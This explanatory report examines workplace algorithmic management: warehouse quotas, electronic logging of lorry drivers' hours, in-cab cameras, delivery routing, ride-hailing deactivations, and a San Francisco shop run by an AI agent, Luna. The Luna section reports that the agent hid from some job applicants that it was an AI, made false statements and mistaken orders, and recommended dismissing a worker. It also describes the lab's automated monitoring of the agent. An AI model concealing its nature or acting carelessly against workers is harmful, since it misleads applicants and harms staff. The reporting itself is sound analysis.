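Washington State's labour department cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 for unsafe conditions in its warehouses. Amazon appealed, and after a trial in 2023 the agency that heard the appeal overturned the citations. The state indicated in 2024 that it would appeal that decision. The decision deserves some weight in Amazon's favour because the witnesses testified under oath and took questions from both sides, unlike the workers who gave accounts to the Senate HELP Committee.

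Federal penalties give a large company little reason to slow the pace of work. The maximum for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024. Over two years the regulator proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations by Amazon. At several warehouses it also recommended fewer repetitions or longer breaks, much as Soteria and Elderwand had.

Senate staff counted four states that had passed laws by December 2024 requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas and the penalties for missing them. A federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would also forbid quotas that leave no time to use the toilet or follow safety rules. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under its own quota law. Amazon responded that it did not have fixed quotas.

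That answer points to a weakness in the laws. An employer can easily disclose a target of 350 items an hour. But if the real risk for workers is ranking among the slowest 5%, nobody knows the pace they need to keep until the week is over, because it depends on how fast everyone else worked. A regulator has to persuade a court that such a ranking is a quota before the duty to disclose it applies. Disclosure also doesn't change the pace. A picker who knows that her target is 62% above the limit for her back still has to meet it.

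New South Wales has avoided the argument over what counts as a quota by extending the Australian state's general safety duties to software that allocates work. Under its law on digital work systems, a business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such a system does not endanger workers' health and safety, and must consider whether the system produces excessive workloads or relies on unreasonable performance measures. An inspector enforcing this kind of duty could ask about the pace directly. An employer whose own staff had calculated a safe limit and proposed a way to enforce it would presumably have to explain why following that limit was not practicable.

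## Lorry and delivery drivers: electronic logs, routes and cameras

American lorry drivers also work against a clock, but the federal government imposed theirs to limit their hours. A driver may work for up to 14 hours a day, driving for up to 11 of them, and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Limits of this kind date from the 1930s. Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, a review of a book about lorry drivers and surveillance, that drivers, employers and customers have been getting round the limits ever since, whenever the limits cost them money.

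Drivers could easily get round the limits on their hours when they kept their own records on paper. In 2015 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates road haulage, issued a rule requiring most long-distance drivers to use an *electronic logging device* instead (*Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*). The device connects to the engine and records driving time automatically, but drivers still have to enter their other work, such as loading, themselves. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began the following April. The rule changed none of the basic limits on hours, according to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices*.

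Electronic logs did leave drivers less room to interpret the hours rules. Suppose a driver starts work at 6 a.m. with 500 miles to cover, and her 14 hours run out at 8 p.m. If the warehouse has loaded her lorry by 9 a.m., she has 11 hours left and, leaving breaks aside, needs to average about 45 miles an hour. If loading takes until noon, she has eight hours and needs to average 62.5. If she then gets sleepy and naps for an hour, she needs to average 71. With a paper log she could have written down a later start, either to make time for the nap or to skip it and drive until midnight.

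The electronic logging device does not stop the lorry, so a driver who has run out of hours can carry on, but the device records that she did, and an inspector may later see it. Her role is now to carry out the legal limit. The American Trucking Associations, which defends the mandate on behalf of large firms, replies in FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* that the device does not keep a tired driver from resting, and that critics blame it for constraints that come from the hours rules. That is true of the device by itself, but the rules constrain drivers much more once they can no longer write their own records.

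### What happened to crashes

There was good reason to expect the mandate to save lives. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large-lorry crashes involve a fatigued driver. *Large trucks*, by the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports that drivers who admit to breaking the hours rules are more likely to say they have recently fallen asleep at the wheel. Investigators are also more likely to find that a driver set off a crash if that driver had an hours or logbook violation. The Department of Transportation forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

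An earlier study for the FMCSA had similar results. It covered 11 haulage firms whose lorries had driven 15.6 billion miles. Lorries with electronic recorders had a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations than those without, and fewer crashes overall. However, these firms had chosen to buy the recorders, and a firm that does so may well be careful in other ways. There were also too few fatigue-related crashes to show whether the recorders prevented them.

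The mandate allowed a better test, because it forced the device on firms that had not wanted it. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small firms, which mostly had to install devices, with large ones that had used them for years. Any changes in freight volumes or the weather in 2018 should have affected both groups, so the difference between their trends estimates the mandate's effect. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The university counts eight large firms in the comparison group, while the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking counts seven.

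Drivers did obey the hours rules more often under the mandate. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an account of an earlier version of the work, the three researchers report that inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0% in its first months and 6.0% under strict enforcement, a fall of 43% overall.

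The same drivers also drove less safely. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week among owner-operators, such as speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, in the first eight months of 2017, and 356 in the same months of 2018. The increase was about 43% for owner-operators, 18.6% for firms with two to six lorries and 6.5% for large firms. The university's summary of the published paper puts the increase for owner-operators at 26%. This figure is probably lower because it includes statistical adjustments that the simple comparison of the two years does not.

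Crashes did not fall. Owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes a week than a year earlier, while large firms had slightly fewer, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Overdrive's *Study* (2022), a trade magazine account, reports a 9% increase for firms with two to 20 lorries. In the published paper, Scott and his co-authors conclude more cautiously that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen.

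Their explanation starts with pay. Most for-hire drivers on interstate routes are paid by how much they deliver, so a driver who used to drive longer than the rules allowed loses income when she no longer can. She can recover some of it by driving faster. The researchers call this *offense displacement*, a criminologists' term for offenders responding to the policing of one offence by committing another. The honest driver in the example above, who left the warehouse at noon, had the same reason to hurry.

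Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found a similar response to a different kind of enforcement. A lorry's accident rate rises sharply just after a roadside inspection, which adds up to 1,803 extra accidents a year. Liang attributes these to drivers and firms taking less care over speed and maintenance because another inspection is unlikely soon. This supports the general idea that drivers adjust to what inspectors check, though it is not evidence about the logging device.

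The study of the mandate is limited because it counts crashes, not crashes per mile, and small firms may have driven more in 2018. The researchers adjusted for this with an index of freight spending and the federal register of haulage firms, but neither measures miles directly. Their count of unsafe driving also depends on how often police catch it. The data end five months after strict enforcement began, when many drivers were still new to the device. The researchers offered to share their data and asked for replications.

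A critic in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* accepted the crash findings but disputed the finding on speeding. He had seen speeding violations fall, and credited the tracking systems that firms often buy with the logging device. These systems can report a lorry's speed to the office. Both sides may be right about different drivers, since an employee whose manager can see her speed has a reason to slow down, while an owner-operator has no manager and a device that checks only her hours.

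Elking (2022) found that the mandate had failed to reduce deaths and may have increased them. However, a study of national deaths would probably miss a reduction as small as the one the government had forecast. Large lorries are involved in more than 4,000 fatal crashes a year, and the forecast was for only 26 fewer deaths, well under 1%. Elking's result does count against any claim that the devices made a large difference to deaths.

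The mandate improved compliance, but there is no good evidence that it reduced crashes. It is plausible, but unproven, that it increased them. *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, by Heller and Sanner, two officials of a hauliers' association, responded to the study by saying that compliance had been the aim all along and that the hours rules needed reform. Their call for reform is reasonable, but their claim about the aim is hard to reconcile with a government forecast that counted crashes, injuries and deaths.

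Regulators have since loosened the hours rules a little. Overdrive reports that drivers can now split their rest in more ways, which lets them pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours a day. If the driver in the example could count her morning wait as rest, her deadline would move from 8 p.m. to as late as 11 p.m., and she could take her nap without having to speed. According to FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), the agency has begun two pilot programmes to study whether more control over their schedules makes drivers safer, which comes close to testing the mechanism directly.

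The agency also withdrew a proposal to fit heavy vehicles with speed limiters, arguing that a lorry moving slower than the surrounding traffic is a hazard. A limiter would have restricted speeding, which Scott and his colleagues think drivers turned to when electronic logs made it harder to exceed their permitted hours.

### What drivers do with the device

For her book *Data Driven*, Karen Levy, a professor of information science at Cornell University, studied lorry drivers and the technology that monitors them. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the book opens with a story from a trade periodical about a team of robot superheroes who cannot rescue humanity because they have worked too long and the law requires them to rest.

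In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says drivers she met took the device to mean that nobody trusted them to know the right thing to do or to tell the truth. Many told her that the industry's real problems were low pay and *detention time*, the hours a driver spends waiting at someone else's loading dock. On this account, the government chose to monitor drivers, who have little control over the wait, and left alone the customers who cause it.

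Levy's work also shows how employers can use a public rule for their own purposes. LPE Project's *Labor under many eyes* compares the mandate to a law requiring everyone to carry a telephone. Because hardly anyone sells a phone that only makes calls, such a law would in practice make everyone carry a smartphone. Haulage firms that have to buy a logging device can likewise get one that does much more than record hours. The government only needs to know whether drivers have rested, but an employer can also use the device to question a driver about a 40-minute stop.

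The evidence on whether employers abuse this is mixed. Researchers working for the FMCSA interviewed drivers at truck stops before the mandate and found no support for the idea that electronic logs lead managers to harass them. But drivers can feel distrusted without being harassed, and the survey took place while the devices were still optional for most firms. More recently, in *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, an interview study of fatigue among lorry drivers, 33 participants described how electronic diaries and monitors might help drivers rest and keep to the rules. Some mentioned warnings that a break was coming up, and none raised privacy as a concern.

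Drivers and firms have also found ways round the device. The obvious gap is work other than driving, which the device cannot detect from the engine. *The Impact of Financial and Non-Financial Work Incentives on the Safety Behavior* cites the sociologist Steve Viscelli's finding that drivers with electronic logs still systematically exceed the limit on working time, because they report part of their day themselves and have a financial reason to leave some of it out. Recording three hours at a loading dock as rest, for example, keeps a driver's log legal without making the driver any less tired.

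Some logs may be false. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn* reports a claim by the president of one haulage firm that competitors with manipulated devices run up to 5,000 miles a week, compared with 2,500 for honest ones. He has an interest in the matter, but if his figure is correct, it is strong evidence of false logs. At 60 miles an hour, 5,000 miles takes 83 hours, which is more than the 77 a lone driver would have by using all 11 permitted hours on all seven days.

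This makes the official compliance figures harder to interpret. In December 2021, only 0.77% of driver inspections found an hours violation, according to Land Line's *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023). Most of the improvement since 2017 is probably real, because an engine record is harder to fake than a paper one. But an inspector who reads a skilfully edited log will count the driver as compliant.

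### Cameras with a coach

In-cab cameras have a better record than the logging device, at least where managers use the recordings to coach drivers. In an FMCSA-funded trial, drivers at two haulage firms made their normal deliveries with video cameras and motion sensors on board. For the first four weeks, the system recorded risky events, such as hard braking, but drivers got no feedback and managers had no access to the recordings. For the next 13 weeks, a light came on when a driver triggered a recording, and managers reviewed the recordings and coached drivers who needed it. Risky events per 10,000 miles fell by 38% at one firm and 52% at the other.

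The trial had no comparison group, and it measured risky events, which are far more common than crashes. The light and the coaching by managers also began together, so the result does not show how much the coaching contributed.

Newer work from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute suggests that coaching does contribute. Researchers there found that it worked better within a week of the event and less well when it was sporadic, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of in cab coaching for trucking fleets* reports. If the camera alone changed behaviour, the timing of the conversation should matter little. At two fleets, severe events were down by 73% and 69% in the two months after the coaching system was removed, according to the trade site Truck Drivers US. Drivers who had only been afraid of the camera would presumably have returned to their old habits. But about 95% of the recorded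 events were of low severity, so these percentages may be based on a small number of severe events.

There is less evidence on crashes themselves. A case study by the NSTSCE, a road-safety research centre, describes a firm whose rate of reportable crashes fell by 31.7% after it combined video coaching with automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and stricter hiring. Another firm relied mainly on driver training and automatic braking, and its rate fell by 19.5%. These two cases don't show how much of the first firm's larger reduction came from the cameras.

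The human coach is probably part of the reason the cameras worked better than the logging device, since she can hear that a driver braked hard because a child ran into the road. But the camera also records the dangerous act itself, and drivers can often stop that act without losing pay. Most of the distracted drivers in the Virginia Tech study, for example, were eating or drinking. The logging device measures hours, which are only a proxy for tiredness, and complying with it can reduce a driver's income. It might work better if firms paid drivers for waiting time, and coaching might work less well if following the advice meant earning less.

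The difference matters for systems that score drivers continuously, like the one in the Amazon van that Doctorow described. These trials tested a camera together with a manager who talked to the driver. A firm that keeps the camera but replaces the manager with a score cannot assume the same benefit, and drivers may try to improve their scores without driving more safely. Researchers who used a buckle sensor to monitor seat-belt use among ambulance crews acknowledged that some drivers may have fastened the belt behind their backs.

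### Who decides the order of the stops

Delivery drivers also take orders about where to go next. Route software starts with a table of estimated travel times between every pair of stops. If *t*(*i*, *j*) is the time from stop *i* to stop *j*, the standard method looks for the order that makes

*t*(depot, first) + *t*(first, second) + … + *t*(last, depot)

as small as possible. Mathematicians call this the *travelling salesman problem*. Ten stops can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, so a person has no hope of comparing them all, and software finds a very good order quickly.

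A route calculation includes only the factors in its data. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) lists congestion, parking and fuel stations among the things that drivers consider but the usual calculation omits. Suppose the shortest order of stops brings a van to a street beside a school at three in the afternoon. A driver who knows the street goes there in the morning instead, which adds four minutes of driving. Her route is worse by the software's measure, but she may have saved ten minutes of looking for somewhere to park.

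Drivers often make such changes. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a public competition to learn from them. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), by one group of entrants, reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final. Amazon released 6,112 routes that its drivers had driven and kept back 3,072 more for testing. The teams had to predict the order of the stops on the hidden routes, and the score depended on how closely a prediction matched the driver's order, regardless of the route's length.

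The routes drivers took were not the shortest. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) confirms earlier findings from the same data that drivers tend to finish one zone before starting the next. A program that learned rules of this kind predicted unseen routes better than one that learned only how much to penalise travel between each pair of stops.

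It is less certain that this pattern of working zone by zone reflects what drivers know. Amazon's software gives drivers a route, which they adjust as they go, but Amazon did not release the original routes. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) suggests that the overall shape of a driven route probably comes from Amazon's algorithms, while the driver makes small local changes. If so, the pattern may come partly from the software, and researchers who attribute it to drivers' experience may be mistaking compliance for skill. Without the original routes, nobody outside the company can separate the drivers' decisions from the software's or tell how often a driver's change improved the route.

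Departing from the shortest route may add only a few minutes of driving. For one route in the data, *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) calculates 172 minutes of travel for the shortest plan, 177 for Amazon's and 174.5 for a compromise. A driver who avoids one bad search for parking could recover the five minutes. But this is a single example, and departures can cause other problems. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) mentions fuel, delivery time and the packing of the van. Because the van is packed in the planned order, a driver who takes stop 40 before stop 12 may have to dig for the parcel.

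Matching drivers' routes therefore does not necessarily improve them. The organisers hoped that learning from drivers would make routes safer and more efficient, but the score did not measure crashes, injuries or time lost to parking. Alibaba's randomised packing experiment tested for improvement, and a similar trial on delivery routes could measure parking time, injuries and driving time.

If such software works, a newcomer could get on her first day the route a veteran would have chosen, but she would have less reason to work out for herself why it goes that way. The company would then be collecting routes from drivers who mostly follow its earlier suggestions, so it would learn less and less from them. It would still need some drivers who know the streets well enough to depart from the plan, for instance when a road closes or a school changes its hours.

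## Andon Market: a shop whose manager is an AI agent

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, software is supposed to run the business, not just assign and time the work as it does at Amazon. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of real enterprises, signed a three-year lease on the premises and handed them over to Luna. Luna is an *AI agent*, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending emails and placing orders. It had $100,000, a company credit card, internet access, a phone line and security cameras. Its instructions were to open a shop and make a profit, and the shop opened on 1 April 2026.

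Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The shelves hold books, candles, games and prints. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the lab's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, cared less about retail profits than about learning what such an agent can and cannot handle. They had earlier put another agent in charge of a vending machine at the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that Luna runs on. That agent lost money at first, and Anthropic's staff talked it into steep discounts.

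At the launch, SFist (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Petersson told the local television station KTVU that the lab would switch to better models as they came out (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). By July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Because the name Luna covers more than one model, what Luna did in April may not be a guide to what it would do on a later model.

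### Hiring, instructions and cameras

Luna could order stock but not unpack it, so it needed staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, and offered some applicants work after a single call.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. The Next Web quotes its explanation that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. When one applicant said she could not see the interviewer's face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna's explanation shows that the fact mattered, since it expected some people not to apply if they knew, though a human recruiter might also leave an unattractive fact out of an advertisement.

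The clerks carry out instructions that Luna sends through the messaging service Slack. Luna gives them tasks, changes their shifts and asks for photographs of the shop, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna can misjudge what the photographs show. Felix Carson, a clerk, told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Luna had repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

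Carson also said he sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back room because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. An Amazon picker who skipped a task would see her rate fall, but Carson seems to lose nothing by it (in the earlier inequality, his loss from refusing is close to zero), so he overrides Luna whenever he thinks he knows better.

The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists surveillance of employees and false statements about the shop among Luna's faults. Luna could watch people closely through the cameras, but the staff who have talked to reporters describe a manager that hardly supervises them.

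The lab supervises Luna more closely. Its staff act as monitors, helped by a separate program that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts them when the agent breaks a rule. They can then step in through Slack.

### What the staff had to put right

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, and changed the plan only after discussing it with the team. A human manager can make the same mistakes, and either way an employee has to fix them, perhaps by giving up a day off.

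A more serious failure came in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy something. Customers order by speaking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline. The employee there could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised him to. Torous and Noorily exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which payment links failed and some messages went unanswered. The mugs they had ordered arrived broken.

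Bainbridge worried about operators who have to take over from a machine after losing the skill to do so. This clerk presumably knew how to sell a mug but did not have permission. An organisation can therefore make even a skilled human backup useless by giving all the authority to the system that has failed. A card reader and a written instruction to use it when Luna does not answer would fix this, and would cost much less than retraining.

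The ordinary procedure for buying something was still slow in September. According to Slashdot, a reporter from the news site SFGATE picked up a can of Olipop soda but had to order it from Luna by telephone because he was not allowed to buy it from Carson. Luna told him that the shop did not sell lollipops.

Luna's purchasing gave the staff other odd jobs. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on the shop floor. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a similar surplus of candles. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to work on the shopfront, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp. These errors cost little and people could correct them, but a mistake about someone's job is harder to repair.

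### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

Andon Labs announced on 14 August 2026 that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The lab's post, quoted in Jay Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026), describes someone who "keeps showing up late" and leaves the shop closed for hours, though some reports said the worker had been absent. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and at least once nobody else was on duty, so the door stayed locked for 68 minutes.

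Luna had written a rule for lateness. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, the employee handbook provided for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and for dismissal if the lateness continued. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will on average be late for the third time at about the fourth shift. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, but even those were enough for a warning if three of them fell within 30 days. Incomplete records therefore probably do not explain the delay. Andon Labs says the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory.

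The worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to a shop, and Luna ordered the worker to stop because nobody else was there to look after Andon Market.

After some months the lab intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for existing policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna first proposed a formal warning and then recommended that the company "part ways" with the employee. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

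The reports conflict on whether the worker had already been warned. The Next Web and Ynetnews say that Luna had given escalating warnings and arranged extra training. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, says that no warning followed 27 documented late arrivals, presumably by more than one employee. Perhaps Luna sent informal reminders that only some reporters counted as warnings. If there was no formal warning, the dismissal skipped a step that Luna's own handbook required, and the people who reviewed it allowed that.

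Luna then moved quickly to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

### Who made the decision

Andon Labs says this is, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss has fired a human employee. In its post, the company acknowledges its own part, conceding that Luna "needed a nudge" (Pirate Wires, 2026), and calls the dismissal "a single event" (quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Barmann's impression was that the people behind the project had led Luna to the decision.

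One way to divide the responsibility is to ask what would have happened if either party had acted differently. Without the lab's prompt, the worker would probably have kept the job for some time, since Luna had already let months go by. If Luna had responded by recommending another chance, the lab might well have accepted that too. Petersson said that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and being patient with a late employee is neither. By this test, both contributed to the outcome, because the lab raised the question and Luna's answer probably settled it.

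But the lab's question was slanted. When an owner tells a manager to reread the attendance policy and then say whether a certain worker is still a good fit, most managers will guess which answer the owner expects. The lab later replayed the scenario with seven leading AI models, which can show how much the recommendation depends on the model. Measuring the effect of the prompt would also require testing different wordings, including one that did not single out an employee.

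The lab's staff had unusually good conditions for deciding whether to approve the firing, with only one case to consider, the full conversation logs and the power to refuse. Petersson said they saw no need to refuse because the policy was clear and the firing was warranted. However, they had also asked for the assessment they were reviewing, so they were hardly an independent check on it. This lack of independence matters wherever the law requires human review of a dismissal.

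The staff seem to have found the dismissal less remarkable than the lab did. An employee told Pirate Wires that the dismissed colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with. He called his own job the easiest he had ever had and Luna "a damn near non-entity", and he worried more about its failure to make money. Carson told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off. Pirate Wires does not name the employee it quotes, so he may be Carson, and neither account comes from the dismissed worker.

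By the workers' account, Luna has little day-to-day authority, and people do most of a manager's work. The lab describes a larger but passive role for Luna. Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner, and he concludes that the AI was not more ruthless than a human would have been. The limited evidence available supports him. In July, apparently after the dismissal, an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded no issue and told the employee not to stress.

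This kind of leniency is pleasant but doesn't give workers much security. For months the dismissed worker had good reason to think that lateness hardly mattered. Then the lab reminded Luna of a forgotten document, and the same behaviour became a reason for dismissal. A stricter manager who gave a formal warning after the third late arrival would have been less friendly, but the worker would have known that lateness mattered and had a chance to change.

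### The employer behind the agent

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and then added, "For now."

If Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab arrange the pay. According to etailment, which cites *Der Spiegel*, the lab has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees paid attention to it. An employee who doesn't know the rules may therefore miss a breach, and so may the lab. But if the employee finds out later, a company still owes the wages or has to answer the complaint.

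Employment by the lab can thus protect workers even when human oversight fails, because an employer can be liable for a mistake that no reviewer noticed. That liability also gives the lab a reason to look for mistakes. *Andon Labs*, the lab's Y Combinator profile, dismisses safety that relies on humans in the loop as "a mirage". That may be right about reviewers who approve a machine's output without checking it, but the lab still relies on people, and on its legal position as an employer, to protect its staff.

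The lab is responsible to an unpaid clerk or a landlord, because Luna spends the lab's money and the lab signed the lease. In that sense, a post published under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, is wrong to claim that Luna owns the outcomes and that the shop's failure would be Luna's own. The post is more accurate when it says that Luna can "technically" fire people, since in the one known case Luna needed the lab to do so.

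In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson complains that the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its models' conduct contains nothing about AIs employing humans. Such guidance might improve a manager like Luna, but it would not give a worker anyone to sue.

On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, AI agents hire people for single tasks, without a standing relationship between worker and company. The number of sign-ups includes people who are merely curious as well as those willing to take such work. Whether agents have become significant employers depends on how many people have received an offer, finished a task and been paid, which the sign-up figure does not measure.

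Liability for this kind of work is unsettled. Suppose an agent pays a woman to collect a parcel, and she falls on a broken stair or damages the contents. If she worked for Andon Market, she and the parcel's owner could both turn to the lab. In this case, the agent cannot pay compensation or appear in court. The obvious party to hold responsible is the person or company that set the agent to work, but she may not know who that is. That party may say it never chose her or saw the instruction, and the marketplace may say it only made the introduction. If the law treats her as self-employed, she may have to bear her own loss and perhaps the cost of the parcel too. Someone could also divide a harmful plan into errands that each look innocent to the person who carries it out.

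The Next Web similarly says the hard question of liability has not yet come up at Andon Market because a company stands behind the agent. More companies may soon face that question. In September 2026 Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that lets outsiders hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a telephone. It is a research preview with a waiting list. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the launch, says the lab acknowledges the risk of unsupervised autonomous companies and calls automated monitoring its first priority. A business that uses Pion and hires staff in its own name would presumably remain their employer, but it might not read the logs as carefully as a laboratory does.

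### The shop in September 2026

Five months after the opening, Andon Market was still open and still losing money. A little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and etailment puts revenue and the cost of running the AI at about $20,000 each. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. SFGATE's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. When Carson spoke to *IEEE Spectrum*, two people had come in during the first hour of his shift, and both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything.

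The real loss is probably larger than the missing $40,000. If the shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent $60,000. About $20,000 of that went on the AI and $37,500 on five months' rent, which leaves $2,500 for stock, decoration and five months of wages. That cannot be enough, so the lab must be paying some costs from another account. Luna once calculated that the shop would break even on sales of about $500 a day. Sales have been about $130 a day, and even $500 would leave only about $3,500 a month for wages and stock after rent and AI costs.

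The shop is subsidised and its founders never expected a profit, so Luna's patience with its staff is weak evidence of how an AI would treat workers when the owner needs the money. An ordinary owner with these accounts would soon tell the manager to cut hours or wages, and nobody knows how Luna would respond. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in the lab's tests, and he fears that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuing goals.

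There is also no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with, so the claim that a person would have acted sooner is Petersson's judgement rather than a finding. The shop had hired only three people before the dismissal, and they knew that a laboratory was watching and that their pay was guaranteed. Reports disagree on which model recommended the dismissal. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and TechFeed names a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. A single dismissal, with a change of model along the way, is too little evidence to estimate how often an agent would forget its rules or recommend firing someone who had done nothing wrong.

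## App drivers and couriers: dismissal by software and what counts as human review

Andon Labs could look closely at the dismissal at Andon Market because the shop had hired only three people. Ride-hailing and delivery companies have thousands of drivers and couriers whom no manager has met, and they use software to make many of the decisions about who may keep working. A driver may learn from a phone message that she has lost her work.

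### From the ride offer to the blocked account

Uber assigns rides by *batched matching*. Its software collects requests for a few seconds and then matches the waiting passengers and nearby drivers together, instead of sending the nearest driver to whoever asked first. Suppose Asha is two minutes from one passenger and three from another, while Ben is four minutes from the first and twelve from the second. If Asha goes to the first passenger and Ben to the second, the two waits total 14 minutes. If they swap, the total is seven, so the software offers Asha the passenger who is farther from her. She sees only that offer.

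Other programs set the fare in advance and average passengers' ratings of each driver. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then also operated in Britain, assigned each driver a fraud probability score and an earning profile. At Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, couriers with a higher "excellence" score could book shifts earlier. A poor score can therefore reduce a worker's income even if the worker is not dismissed.

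A *deactivation* blocks a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, so she can't get jobs. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters, August 2026) that Uber's software looks for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raise the fare or trips that a driver accepts without meaning to complete. Uber says the software sends a warning to its Operational Risk team, whose members decide whether to end the driver's contract. The value of their approval depends on what information they can see.

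A reviewer might have full authority to reverse a deactivation but only thirty seconds for each case and no information beyond the software's fraud score. She could reverse every deactivation with a score below 90, say, but the company could get the same result by raising the software's threshold to 90.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of a platform's 100,000 drivers cheat, and the software flags 90% of the cheats and 1% of the honest drivers. It flags 900 cheats and 990 honest drivers, and our reviewer cannot tell them apart. At thirty seconds each, the 1,890 cases take her just under 16 hours. If she spent ten minutes on each and looked at the trips themselves, they would take 315 hours, or about eight working weeks.

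Platforms want the software because, without it, reviewers would have to search all 100,000 records to find the 1,000 cheats. Fraud hurts passengers, who pay for the detours, and honest drivers, who lose trips to the cheats. A driver who has tampered with the app can keep collecting fares until someone reviews the case, so a company has reason to suspend the driver before the review.

Software also applies the same threshold to everyone, which avoids the favouritism by managers that some of Amazon's pickers complained about. But it repeats its errors just as consistently, so a program that mistakes a diversion round roadworks for a padded fare will wrongly flag every driver who takes the diversion.

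Platforms have a reason to keep the details of their fraud checks secret, since a cheat who knows which pattern triggers a warning can avoid it. But a driver who does not know which trip she is accused of falsifying cannot explain that roadworks affected her route.

### What the Amsterdam courts made of Uber's reviewers

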